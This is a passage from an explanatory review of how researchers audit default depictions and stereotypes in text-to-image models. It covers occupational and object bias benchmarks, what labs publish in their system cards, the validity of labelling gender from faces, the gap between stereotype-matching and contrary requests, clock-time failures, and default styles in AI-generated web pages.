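Early audits such as DALL-Eval, *Stable Bias* and a study by Bianchi and others, all from 2023, mostly put occupations into templates such as "a photo of a [profession]". Templates keep the wording constant and make it easy to compare the results with labour statistics. However, they cover only the attributes researchers thought to check, usually gender and skin tone or race, and reveal little about how models depict people in fuller scenes. Dai and colleagues found a default that an audit of occupations would miss. They prompted four models for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, and all four drew a white couple.

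TIBET and OpenBias, both from 2024, use a language model to suggest which attributes might be skewed for a given prompt. A vision model can then check the pictures for them. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *When Cars Have Stereotypes* that OpenBias detects brands, colours and styles that the prompt didn't ask for. This approach can reveal skews the auditor didn't expect, but only in attributes that the language model suggests. It also involves many comparisons, so some attributes will look skewed by chance, which the auditor can catch by checking them again on new pictures.

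Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also set out to measure bias without choosing social categories in advance. They tested their measures on four models and on two versions of each that they had deliberately biased. This is a useful way to check that a measure responds to the right thing, but it doesn't show whether a given score in an ordinary model is large enough to matter.

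BiasIG is much larger, with 47,040 prompts covering 179 occupations, 11 kinds of social relation and 12 pairs of opposite characteristics, such as rich and poor. Some prompts leave sex, race and age open, and others specify them. Luo and colleagues compare the images generated for occupation prompts with US labour statistics, and those for other prompts with world population figures. They describe these references as practical proxies, not as targets that every model should meet.

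Their main score for defaults is easy to misread. It treats the generated shares and the reference shares as two lists of numbers and computes the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the lists point in the same direction:

score = (cosine similarity + 1) ÷ 2

Cosine similarity can be as low as −1, but only if some of the numbers are negative. Shares are never negative, so the score can't fall below 0.5. Compared with equal shares, the 92 men and 8 women in the example would score 0.88, and 100 men and no women would still score 0.85. Compared with the 70% reference, the 92 men and 8 women would score 0.97.

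Luo and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, which scored between 82 and 89 out of 100. These scores combine sex, race and age, so they don't directly give the share of men, but models with such scores can be strongly skewed. For "an attractive person", PixArt-Σ drew women in 83% of pictures, and White and young people in all of them.

BiasIG also distinguishes two patterns of skew by comparing prompts with opposite connotations. Suppose the reference share of White people is 50%. A model that draws 80% White people for both "rich" and "poor" counts as showing "ignorance", because it overrepresents them for both prompts. If it draws 80% for "rich" and 30% for "poor", it counts as showing "discrimination". On a scale from 0 for pure ignorance to 100 for pure discrimination, all eight models scored between 62 and 66.

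Luo and colleagues conclude that a shortage of training pictures of some groups can't be the whole explanation. The results suggest that the models connect groups with particular traits, but the researchers didn't vary the training data. The classification is also coarse. Suppose a model drew 95% of people as White for "rich" and 60% for "poor". It would count as ignorant under the rule because both figures exceed 50%, even though it links wealth with being White.

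More surprisingly, specifying a person's ethnicity can change the model's default gender. When the prompt was "tennis player", SDXL-Turbo drew women 51% of the time. When Luo and colleagues added "South Asian", the share of women fell to 22%, and with "East Asian" it fell to 35%. An audit that didn't specify ethnicity would have found a nearly even gender split.

### Measuring variety in ordinary objects

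Image models also have defaults for objects, but there is often no obvious reference distribution to compare them with. For example, nobody publishes statistics on cookie shapes. Rassin and colleagues therefore measure variety, using normalised entropy. For each of 100 everyday concepts, a language model wrote three prompts with a common setting and three with an unusual one, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. It also proposed attributes and their possible values. The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt from each of 12 models, 720,000 in total, and GPT-4o labelled them.

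No model's pictures were especially varied. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, scores ranged from 0.47 for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.64 for some older models. Rassin and colleagues call it a "default behavior" when at least 80% of the pictures of a concept share one value of an attribute. In one case, for example, 98% of the cookies were round. Depending on the model, 39% to 56% of the combinations of concept and attribute had such a default.

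These figures pool six prompts per concept. The average score was 0.57 for pooled prompts but 0.44 for single prompts, because different settings produce different values. For example, a Christmas prompt may produce tree-shaped cookies. Someone who repeats one prompt will therefore see less variety than the pooled score suggests.

A model can produce more varied pictures by failing to follow the prompt, so more variety isn't always better. In GRADE, models whose pictures more often fitted none of the listed values tended to score higher for variety, with a correlation of 0.8. The researchers examined a sample of these pictures and found that 80% didn't show the requested object. Larger models produced less varied pictures, but Rassin and colleagues caution that the 12 models also differ in training data and design, so size may not be the cause.

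GRADE also compared pictures generated by three versions of Stable Diffusion with training pictures whose captions didn't specify the attribute. The attribute's distributions in the two sets differed by only 10 to 13 percentage points when the prompts were the training captions, and by 17 or 18 when the prompts were new. Like their pictures of mechanics, these models' pictures of objects largely follow the training pictures whose captions leave the detail out.

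*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to estimate the probability that a picture shows each possible value of an attribute, rather than giving the picture a single label. A value's score is its average probability across the pictures minus the average for the attribute's other values. Suppose that pictures from the prompt "a table in a living room" get average probabilities of 0.9 for wood, 0.2 for metal and 0.1 for plastic. The scores are then 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45. The summary figure is 1 minus the average absolute score, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

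The wording of the labeller's question also matters. When Teotia and colleagues asked whether a picture showed "a metal dining table in a living room", the living room affected the answer, so they shortened the text to "a metal dining table".

The benchmark covers 30 kinds of object and leaves out people because the right variety for people is a question of values. As models grew from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), they became less varied by default but better at producing unusual values on request. A low score for default variety therefore doesn't mean that a model can't draw anything else. An older model, for instance, drew refrigerators in few colours by default but drew others when the prompt named them. In one model with known training data, variety in the training pictures correlated with variety in the defaults at 0.85.

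### Which groups do plain objects resemble?

A picture of a car can reflect assumptions about who the car is for, even if it shows no people. Choi and colleagues tested this with cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. For each object, they compared a plain prompt, such as "car, one product only, no people", with nine others that each added a group, as in "car for women". The groups were young adults, middle-aged people, elderly people, men, women, and White, Black, Asian and Latinx people. Each of five models generated 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000.

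GPT-4o labelled eight attributes in each picture. Four applied to every object: the object's colour, the background colour, whether there was text on the object, and whether there was text in the background. GPT-4o chose the other four after looking at sample pictures for each object and model. For cars, these included body type and headlight design.

The researchers then compared the labels from the plain prompt with those from each group's prompt using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. If all laptops from the plain prompt were silver, and those from a group's prompt were half silver and half pink, the divergence for colour would be 0.31. Averaging over the eight attributes gives one figure per group, and the plain pictures most resemble those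 of the group with the lowest figure.

Averaged over all models and objects, middle-aged people had the lowest divergence, at 0.222, followed by White people at 0.234 and men at 0.266. The highest figures were for elderly people (0.302), women (0.295) and Latinx people (0.291). Looking at age, gender and ethnicity separately shows how consistent this was:

| Model | Closest age group | Closest gender | Closest ethnic group |
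|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | Middle-aged (0.242) | Men (0.327) | White (0.253) |
| Imagen 4 | Middle-aged (0.240) | Men (0.306) | White (0.279) |
| FLUX.2 Pro | Middle-aged (0.230) | Women (0.286) | White (0.186) |
| Qwen-Image | Middle-aged (0.196) | Men (0.189) | Asian (0.233) |
| SDXL | Young and middle-aged (both 0.203) | Men (0.190) | White (0.211) |

The pattern is clearest for middle age and fairly consistent for White people. It is weaker for men, who were the closest of the nine groups only in Qwen-Image and SDXL. Rankings of the groups correlated only modestly across models and objects, at 0.37 on average, although Choi and colleagues call the default remarkably robust.

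Two sets of 20 pictures would differ somewhat even if they came from the same prompt. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the pictures between the plain prompt and the group's prompt 10,000 times and recomputed the divergence each time. The actual divergence was statistically significant at the 1% level in 269 of 360 comparisons, including 70 of 72 for GPT Image-1 but only 18 of 72 for SDXL. SDXL's figures of around 0.2 may therefore be mostly noise, and its row in the table deserves little weight.

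Naming a group in the prompt often changed the depicted object in crude ways. GPT Image-1 drew hatchbacks instead of sedans for young adults, and light pink toasters instead of silver ones for women. FLUX.2 Pro drew wristwatches instead of wall clocks for men. Qwen-Image put faces of people from the named group on objects, such as an Asian woman's face on a laptop screen. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew menstrual cups when prompted for a "cup for women", though arguably that is a legitimate reading of an ambiguous request.

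Ambiguity may also affect the results on ethnicity, because "White" and "Black" are colour words and the models may have taken them partly as instructions about colour. GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image made all 20 cars for White people white, and Qwen-Image made all 20 backpacks for Black people black. Taking the names as colours would usually make the pictures less like the plain ones, so it doesn't readily explain why the pictures for White people were closest to them. The ambiguity does make it harder to compare these two groups with Asian and Latinx people.

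Choi and colleagues counted 852 cases (26.6%) in which all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute, such as rose gold for FLUX.2 Pro's laptops for women. The percentage implies a total of 3,200, the number of combinations of model, object, prompt and attribute, so the total seems to include the plain prompts and unremarkable features such as a background without text. Even when all 20 pictures match, the model may sometimes produce other values, since a value with a true rate of 86% would appear in all 20 about 5% of the time.

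Imagen 4 and SDXL appeared more varied than the other models, but partly because they didn't always follow the prompt. SDXL drew people or more than one product in 56.4% of its pictures, and Imagen 4 did so in 22.2%. As in GRADE, images that don't match the prompt can make a model seem more varied.

The labels were fairly reliable. A member of the team who hadn't worked on the labelling agreed with 92.3% of 1,040 labels. Two other vision-language models labelled three combinations of model and object and produced similar divergences, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between labellers. The researchers also repeated part of the audit on Nano Banana 2, using only cars and laptops, and it too made every laptop for women rose gold.

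Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts reduced the differences between groups by 31% on average in the three models tested. But the pictures within a group became more varied only in FLUX.2 Pro. They became more uniform in GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image, though the overall change in uniformity wasn't statistically significant. In GPT Image-1, cars for men and cars for women converged on nearly the same design, which would look like a success to an auditor who measured only the differences between groups.

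### Comparing countries and regions

The same method works for places. An auditor can compare pictures from the prompt "a house" with pictures from "a house in Nigeria", "a house in Japan" and so on, to see which country's pictures the first set most resembles. Choi and colleagues suggest extending their audit in this way, with prompts such as "car in Nigeria", but they haven't done so. They cite two 2023 audits, by Basu and others and by Hall and others, which found that image models default to Western-looking scenes and draw some regions less realistically than others.

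Such comparisons can mislead because the pictures for "a house in Nigeria" show what the model associates with Nigeria, which may itself be a stereotype. If a model draws every Nigerian house as a village hut, a picture of a city apartment will look un-Nigerian by comparison, although many Nigerians live in apartments. Real photographs or residents' judgements would be a better reference, but a single reference for a large country still hides the differences within it.

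For depictions of people, the reference distribution depends on which country's data is used. BiasIG's occupational figures come from the United States, so its scores for a "nurse" or an "engineer" measure how far the model departs from American workplaces, even when the user is in another country. Luo and colleagues justify this partly by citing research that occupational patterns of gender and age are broadly similar across developed economies. This justification is weaker for users outside those economies, and it doesn't cover race.

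### What laboratories publish about their own models

Outside auditors can only study the finished product, whereas a laboratory can test a model before release and at every stage of its pipeline. The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on image generation in GPT-4o. It used prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", with 20 attempts each, and compared the results with those of the older DALL·E 3:

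| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| People labelled as white | 90% | 67% |
| People labelled as light-skinned | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o's pictures were more varied on every row of the table, but not every group appeared more often. The share of people labelled as Black rose from 0% to 19%, while the share labelled as East Asian fell from 7% to 2%. The labeller put no one from either model's pictures in the darkest of four skin-tone categories.

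The test in the rows on variety is easy to pass, since one exception in 20 attempts is enough. A prompt that produced men 92% of the time, like the CEO prompt in the example, would pass about 81% of the time. Even so, GPT-4o produced only one gender in all 20 attempts for more than half of the prompts.

OpenAI's entropy figures also suggest that GPT-4o's overall gender split looks more balanced than what a user sees for any one prompt. A split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of 0.74 bits, but OpenAI reports 0.27, probably because it computed the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. In that case, some prompts would produce nearly all men and others nearly all women.

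OpenAI also checked for the opposite mistake, in which a model adds variety where history or the prompt rules it out, as with "the founding fathers". GPT-4o produced the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. The company says its figures don't imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wants pictures from underspecified prompts to suit the user's location. It reports these results without an error rate for its automated labels, so readers can't correct for labelling mistakes.

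OpenAI's more recent system cards contain no such evaluation. The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) both focus on whether the system blocks prohibited pictures, such as sexual or extremist ones. Neither gives the share of men, women or racial groups in pictures generated from underspecified prompts.

Google has published even less. Its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that specialised teams evaluated "representation" but gives no results. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2, reports human ratings of quality and editing. It lists an automatic rating of the diversity of artistic styles among its methods, but gives no demographic figures. Either company may have measurements that it hasn't released.

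Outside researchers fill part of this gap. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-VL rate pictures from neutral prompts from 0 to 5 (most stereotypical). GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, compared with 3.22 for the older Stable Diffusion 3. GPT Image 2 also matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures, so a newer model can follow prompts almost perfectly and still have strong defaults. The researchers chose the scenes because Qwen-Image depicted them stereotypically, so these averages don't show how often ordinary requests produce a stereotype.

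### Is it sound to label gender or race from a face?

A basic objection to most of these audits is that nobody can see a person's gender or race in a picture. Gender depends partly on how people understand themselves, and racial categories differ between countries. A generated person has no self-understanding or ancestry, so there is no correct gender or race label for the image.

The usual reply is that an audit measures how people look to viewers, which is why careful studies refer to "apparent" gender. If 92 of 100 pictures of a CEO look like men to almost everyone, viewers will see mostly male CEOs, whatever one thinks about gender. On this view, the 100% accuracy for sex in BiasIG's test means that the labeller agreed with ten annotators about appearances.

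The reply works less well when auditors compare appearances with labour statistics, which usually rely on how people describe themselves in surveys. It also leaves the measurement circular, because labellers rely on cues such as long hair and make-up. A model that started to draw women with short hair and no make-up might appear to draw fewer women, and audits could then favour models that draw women stereotypically.

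The choice of categories raises a similar difficulty. Luo and colleagues use only male and female because they don't think anyone can reliably recognise non-binary people by sight. Their audit therefore can't detect whether a model leaves non-binary people out. But adding a non-binary category would require a rule about what non-binary people look like, which would also be a stereotype. Luo and colleagues have no Latino category for much the same reason, whereas OpenAI counts Latino people separately. Someone OpenAI's labeller classes as Latino might count as White in BiasIG, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

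Auditors can avoid some of this by labelling narrower features, such as hair length or skin tone. OpenAI reports skin tone alongside race. Luo and colleagues object that skin tone misses much of what people perceive as race. The category "East Asian", for example, covers a wide range of skin tones. Auditing objects avoids faces, but Choi and colleagues still had to name groups in their prompts. They acknowledge that their categories simplify fluid and overlapping identities.

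How much the objection matters depends on the size of the skew and the number of categories. In the CEO example, viewers would have to disagree with the labeller about 42 of the 92 apparent men to make the split even. A racial breakdown into seven categories is much more sensitive to such disagreements, because moving a few people between "White", "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" can change which groups seem to be missing.

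## Whether a default is a preference: requests that go against it

Suppose two image models both draw a man whenever the prompt asks for a mover without specifying gender. A user then asks each for a woman mover 100 times. The first model draws 100 women, and the second draws 50 women and 50 men. Only the second has an implicit preference, because it often draws men even when asked for women. An audit that used only the plain prompt would miss this difference, because both models have a default rate of 100% for "man".

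A user who wants a woman in the picture only has to ask the compliant model for one, but will need about eight attempts to get four pictures of women movers from the other model.

The success gap measures how much more often a model fulfils requests that agree with a stereotype than requests that contradict it. If both models always draw a man on request, the compliant model has a gap of 0 percentage points and the other a gap of 50.

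### Which senses of "preference" fit

Economists often infer a preference from choices alone, for example when a shopper keeps buying tea even though coffee costs the same. By this weak definition, any skewed default is a preference, but so is a loaded die's tendency to land on six. A stronger definition requires the tendency to persist when someone asks for something else. Experiments can test for this by adding a contrary request to the prompt.

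A wish or a goal would involve more than that. A person who wanted the mover to be a man might notice that a draft showed a woman and find a way to change it. The experiments on image models don't test for anything like this. They compare prompts with pictures, and statistical habits learned in training could produce all of their results.

### Asking for both sides of a stereotype

Dai and colleagues built IMPLICIT-Bench to measure a default and the response to requests in the same scene. They started with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs for testing stereotypes in language models. One pair describes either Jerome or Tom as fast and athletic, and relies on the names to suggest race. A language model turned each usable pair into a scene with three prompts:

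- a neutral prompt, such as "A person sprinting on a track field"
- a matching request, which adds the stereotypical value ("A Black person")
- a contrary request, which adds the opposite value ("A White person").

Qwen-Image drew three pictures for each prompt, and two vision-language models scored them from 0 to 5 for how strongly they showed the stereotype. The researchers then calculated

lean = |neutral score − contrary score| − |neutral score − matching score|

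Suppose the neutral picture scores 4, the matching one 5 and the contrary one 1. The neutral picture is 3 points from the contrary one and 1 point from the matching one, so the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. A positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. Each of the benchmark's 1,831 scenes had a positive average lean from at least one of the two scoring models. Only 978 would have passed if a positive average lean had been required from both.

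To measure defaults and success rates, a labeller chose whether each picture showed the stereotypical value, the opposite value or neither. Qwen3-VL labelled 52.5% of the neutral pictures as showing the stereotypical value (the default rate) and only 5.4% as showing the opposite. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 37.0% and 3.5%.

According to Qwen3-VL, matching requests succeeded in 72.0% of pictures and contrary requests in 48.1%, a success gap of 23.9 points. The gap depended heavily on the strength of the default:

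| Neutral pictures that show the stereotype | Scenes | Matching request succeeds | Contrary request succeeds | Contrary request gives the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All 3 | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

The mover example comes from the benchmark. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt asked for "a woman mover".

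The pattern doesn't depend on one labeller or on the original pictures. When GPT-5.4 both grouped the scenes and labelled the pictures, the gap among scenes with the strongest default was 37.6 points, and 22.6% of contrary requests produced the stereotype. When Dai and colleagues used new seeds for 300 of the scenes, the gap among those with the strongest default was 45.7 points.

They also repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 3, which they had not used to choose the scenes. Matching requests succeeded 61.6% of the time and contrary requests 33.0%. There was no gap in scenes where none of the model's three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. Where all three did, the gap was 58.6 points, and 47.6% of contrary requests produced the stereotype.

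### Why the gap widens

In Qwen-Image, contrary requests succeeded more often in scenes with a strong default (53.5%) than in scenes without one (38.9%). The gap between matching and contrary requests was still wider in scenes with a strong default, because matching requests succeeded far more often there. A matching request is easy to fulfil when the model would have drawn the stereotype anyway.

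A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose the added word takes effect in a share q of the pictures, and in the rest the model draws what it would have drawn for the neutral prompt. Let d be the default rate of the stereotype, and suppose the opposite value never appears by default. Then

success rate of contrary requests = q

success rate of matching requests = q + (1 − q) × d

success gap = (1 − q) × d

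If q is 0.535, the gap is 0 without a default (d = 0) and 46.5 points with a complete one (d = 1). The measured gap in the strongest group was 43.8 points. A model could therefore produce a gap that widens as the default gets stronger, even if the added word were equally unreliable in every scene.

A default can make a contrary request fail, and it can also influence what appears when such a request fails. IMPLICIT-Bench provides good evidence of the second effect. In the scenes with the strongest default, about two thirds of the failed contrary requests produced the stereotype, compared with about one in twenty in scenes without a default. Some of that difference may arise because the scenes without a default include more attributes that are hard to see in a picture.

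The evidence that defaults cause the failures is much weaker. Dai and colleagues describe the link between default strength and failure as a correlation, and they didn't alter a default to see whether the success rate would change.

Contrary requests have a large effect even when the default is strong. In the group with the strongest defaults, every picture from a neutral request showed the stereotype, but only 31.0% did after a contrary request. Qwen-Image has an implicit preference in many of these scenes, but it is usually not overwhelming.

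### Limits of the benchmark

The benchmark covers only scenes chosen for their defaults, and its wording may also push the picture toward one value. In a sample of 300 candidate scenes, a language model judged only 37% of the neutral prompts to be free of hints at either value. A contrary request can therefore name one value while the rest of the sentence suggests the other.

Some attributes are also hard to read from a picture. Dai and colleagues identified four: socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality. For these, the labellers answered "neither" for more than 70% of neutral pictures, and matching and contrary requests each succeeded in at most 12% of cases. Leaving out these 151 scenes hardly changes the result for the strongest group, with matching requests succeeding in 97.3% of the remaining pictures and contrary requests in 54.2%.

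A similar problem remains in some of the other scenes. One triplet contrasts "a smart chess player" with "a dumb chess player". It's unclear how a picture of someone looking at a chessboard should show the difference, and a labeller that associates chess with intelligence may choose "smart" either way. Contrary requests for such traits could appear to fail because of the labeller's own stereotype, so a request for a woman mover is a clearer test.

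Twelve student volunteers from the research group judged 100 scenes and confirmed a real stereotype in 75.9% of their answers. Their average picture ratings correlated with those of the two scoring models at 0.76 and 0.78.

GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 received only the neutral prompts. Their average stereotype scores were close to Qwen-Image's 3.39, so they too have defaults in these scenes. Although they matched the prompts almost perfectly, the study doesn't show whether they have implicit preferences, because a neutral prompt doesn't ask for anything that contradicts the default.

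### Weakening a default when the stereotype is known

Dai and colleagues also tried two ways to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults without retraining it. In one, a language model rewrote the neutral prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. In the other, called steering, they changed the prompt's encoding, which is the set of numbers that represents it inside the image model. They encoded a stereotypical text and its opposite, subtracted one from the other, and added twice the difference to the neutral prompt's encoding.

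Both methods could use either the correct stereotype for the scene or one that a search retrieved from the benchmark's collection. The rewriter could also work without a stereotype, in which case it turned the mover prompt into "A professional mover assisting with a relocation, dressed in work attire", which doesn't address gender. With the correct stereotype, it wrote "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender".

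A method can reduce stereotypes by drawing something else entirely, so the researchers used a score that also requires the picture to match the prompt:

score = 100 × average of [match × (1 − stereotype score ÷ 5)]

Match is 1 if the picture shows what the neutral prompt describes and 0 otherwise. A matching picture with a stereotype score of 2 therefore gets 60 points, and a picture of the wrong scene gets 0.

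| Method | Average stereotype score | Prompt match | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting without a stereotype | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting with a retrieved stereotype | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Rewriting with the correct stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering with the scene's matching and contrary requests | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |

The search retrieved the correct stereotype for only 40% of the prompts. When the researchers removed the correct stereotype from the collection, no method improved the combined score. For an army commander, the correct contrast was between intimidating and kind, but the search retrieved one between smart and scruffy clothes. A developer who wants to use these methods would first have to work out which stereotype each prompt is likely to evoke.

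Even the gains with the correct stereotype are uncertain, because Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures. When another vision-language model, InternVL3, scored a subset of 297 scenes, stereotyping was again lower, but the combined score did not improve significantly. The score also doesn't measure balance, so a method that replaced every male mover with a woman could score highly. The trial used only neutral prompts, so it doesn't show whether contrary requests would succeed more often afterwards.

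### Clocks, wine glasses and left-handed writers

Clocks make it easier to check whether a model followed a request. Watch advertisements almost always show 10:10, and image models tend to draw the same time. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 models with prompts for three identical clocks. When the prompt didn't give a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, the share of pictures with all three clocks at 10:10 fell from 69% to 21%, but all three clocks were correct in only 34% of pictures. Describing each hand's position in words didn't help, with 30% fully correct. Adding a diagram of the dials to that description raised the fully correct share to 75%.

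Current models therefore still fail at this, but some don't. Five models show how much they differ:

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gives no time | Pictures fully correct with digits | Pictures fully correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
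| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 are much like the two models in the thought experiment. Both nearly always draw 10:10 by default, but when the prompt gave times in digits, Seedream drew them all correctly, while MAI still drew 10:10 on every clock. Ideogram rarely drew 10:10 by default but never got all three clocks right when the times were given in digits, so a strong default can't be the main reason for its failures.

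Nine pictures per model is a small sample. However, Cazzaniga repeated the test on another platform that offered 12 of the models, and Seedream 5 Pro and Ideogram 4.5 showed the same pattern there, with 18 pictures each. AI models read the clocks without being given the requested times. The two main readers agreed on 96% of clocks in the main study, though both could have made some of the same mistakes.

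The evidence for other well-known examples is much weaker. According to Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't draw a completely full glass of wine, while GPT-4o mostly came close. Changing the wording to "filled to the brim" made little difference. Rapidata, which sells human feedback, then trained Stable Diffusion on people's choices between pairs of the model's own pictures, and the glasses became fuller. This suggests the model could already draw somewhat fuller glasses and training made them more common. But Rapidata gives no success rates, and the models it compared are no longer current.

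The evidence on left-handed writers is anecdotal and dates from early 2025, after India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that AI couldn't draw people writing with their left hand. PetaPixel's *Indian Prime Minister Says AI Can’t Generate Images of Left-Handed People Writing* (2025) describes asking DALL-E for a left-handed writer and getting a right-handed one. BOOM's *AI Can Reimagine the World* reports similar failures with Meta AI and ChatGPT. These attempts don't establish a failure rate or show what current models do.

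Measuring that rate automatically would be difficult, because vision-language models also have trouble with left hands. In tests on first-person footage, *SOMA* (2026) found that 35 of 37 models identified right hands more accurately than left. Accuracy on left hands ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%. An automatic labeller could therefore mistake many correct pictures of left-handed writers for failures.

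### Strong default or missing skill?

A model that produces its default despite a contrary request may do so because it isn't good at rare combinations. Training pictures show few women movers and few clocks at 6:50, so the model has few examples of either to learn from. When it fails at such a request, the default is the most likely result.

A model can lack the skill to draw something, or the skill to work out from the words what to draw. MAI Image 2.5 can evidently draw clocks at the requested times, because it did so in all nine pictures for which it was given a diagram. But the diagram showed the angles of the hands, so the result doesn't show whether, without one, the model had failed to turn the digits into angles or the 10:10 default had overridden them. Some models copied the diagram's flat style, which may have made the clocks easier to draw. In an earlier pilot, Cazzaniga found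 six pictures in which the model had written the requested time on the dial but drawn the hands at 10:10.

A training experiment suggests that image models, at least older ones, have difficulty turning a time given in words into the angles of clock hands. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) first tested four open models, which placed both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on synthetic clocks that covered nearly every minute of the 12-hour dial, without an excess of 10:10. Even with these varied examples, accuracy stayed below 1% when the model received the time only as ordinary text. When special inputs encoded the angles directly, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which automatic reader checked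 the clocks.

The same four models did no better with fractions of round objects, such as part of a pizza. About 20% of their pictures came within 0.10 of the requested fraction, which is about as well as a model would do by always drawing half. The requested and depicted fractions were almost uncorrelated. After training with the special inputs, accuracy rose to 89.5%.

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu et al., 2026) tested 14 models on scenes that break the laws of nature or society. Even when the prompt described the visible result, every model did worse on these scenes than on ordinary ones. According to one of two labellers, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.83 to 0.35 and Nano Banana Pro's from 0.95 to 0.67.

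Follow-up tests on ten of the open models help to explain the drop:

- For pairs of things that rarely occur together, the models scored 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for common pairs.
- For simple symbolic rules, they scored only 0.19 to 0.61 even when the rules were true of the real world. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 for both true and altered rules.
- When the researchers replaced the names of objects or attributes with descriptions, to avoid evoking the usual picture, scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.09.

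These results suggest that the models fail on scenes with altered laws mainly because they lack skill, since they often failed to apply a rule even when no default opposed it. Lack of skill explains the woman mover less well, because that request only involves an uncommon pairing, and the models handled most of those.

When a model fails to produce something unusual, the result is not always the default. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes how hard it is to produce pictures with unusual features, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. Some of the rejected pictures were ambiguous or poor in quality. A study of requests that go against a default should therefore record what each failed picture shows, as Dai and colleagues did.

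An easy first check would be to generate many pictures from the same request that goes against the default, using a different seed each time. If some pictures show a convincing woman mover, the model can draw one, and its failures with other seeds need another explanation. But we can't determine from this check whether the default causes those failures, because the model may simply be unreliable at drawing women movers.

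To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the default without changing how many examples of the rare combination the model is trained on. They could do this by naming a person's gender in some captions and leaving it out of others. For example, they could train several copies of a small model on the same 1,000 pictures of women captioned "a woman mover" and the same 1,000 pictures of women captioned "a mover". The number of pictures of men captioned "a mover" would vary from 1,000 in one copy's training data to 20,000 in another's, with unrelated pictures added to keep the totals equal. If the models reproduce the proportions in their data, the share of men they generate for the prompt "a mover" will rise from about 50% to about 95%.

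The researchers would then ask every copy for a woman mover. If success falls as the number of men rises, the default is causing failures. If success stays the same, the default only determines what appears when a request fails for some other reason. In a separate set of copies, they could keep the pictures captioned "a mover" fixed and add more captioned "a woman mover". If success rises there, too few training examples were part of the problem, though the default could also be a cause.

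Clocks would suit a first version of this experiment, since a program can render any number of them showing any time. The researchers would need a model that can already follow times given as text. Otherwise, accuracy might be near zero at every strength of the default.

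## Colour, typefaces and layout in generated websites

When someone asks a language model for a landing page without describing its look, the result almost always has the Inter typeface (a plain sans-serif that many websites and apps use), purple gradients on a white background and little animation, according to Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025). West also lists rounded cards with soft shadows and a row of three boxes with icons in *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)*.

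These descriptions are impressions from people who have seen many generated pages. Neither source reports how often each feature appears by default.

### Why purple?

The most popular explanation concerns Tailwind, a library of ready-made styles, each with a short class name. A developer who wants an indigo button adds "bg-indigo-500" to its code, where "bg" stands for background and 500 for a medium shade. Developers copy these names along with the examples they find online. If a model's training data contains many indigo buttons, "indigo" becomes a likely continuation after "bg-" in a button's code.

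A colour can dominate the output even if it makes up less than half of the training data. Suppose 30% of the buttons in the training data are indigo and seven other colours have 10% each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these shares before rescaling them, which raises indigo's share to 0.09 ÷ 0.16, or about 56%. The first button then influences the rest of the page, because most pages have one main colour. Early choices can also shape the layout in this way. After one card in a three-column grid, the most likely next element is another card.

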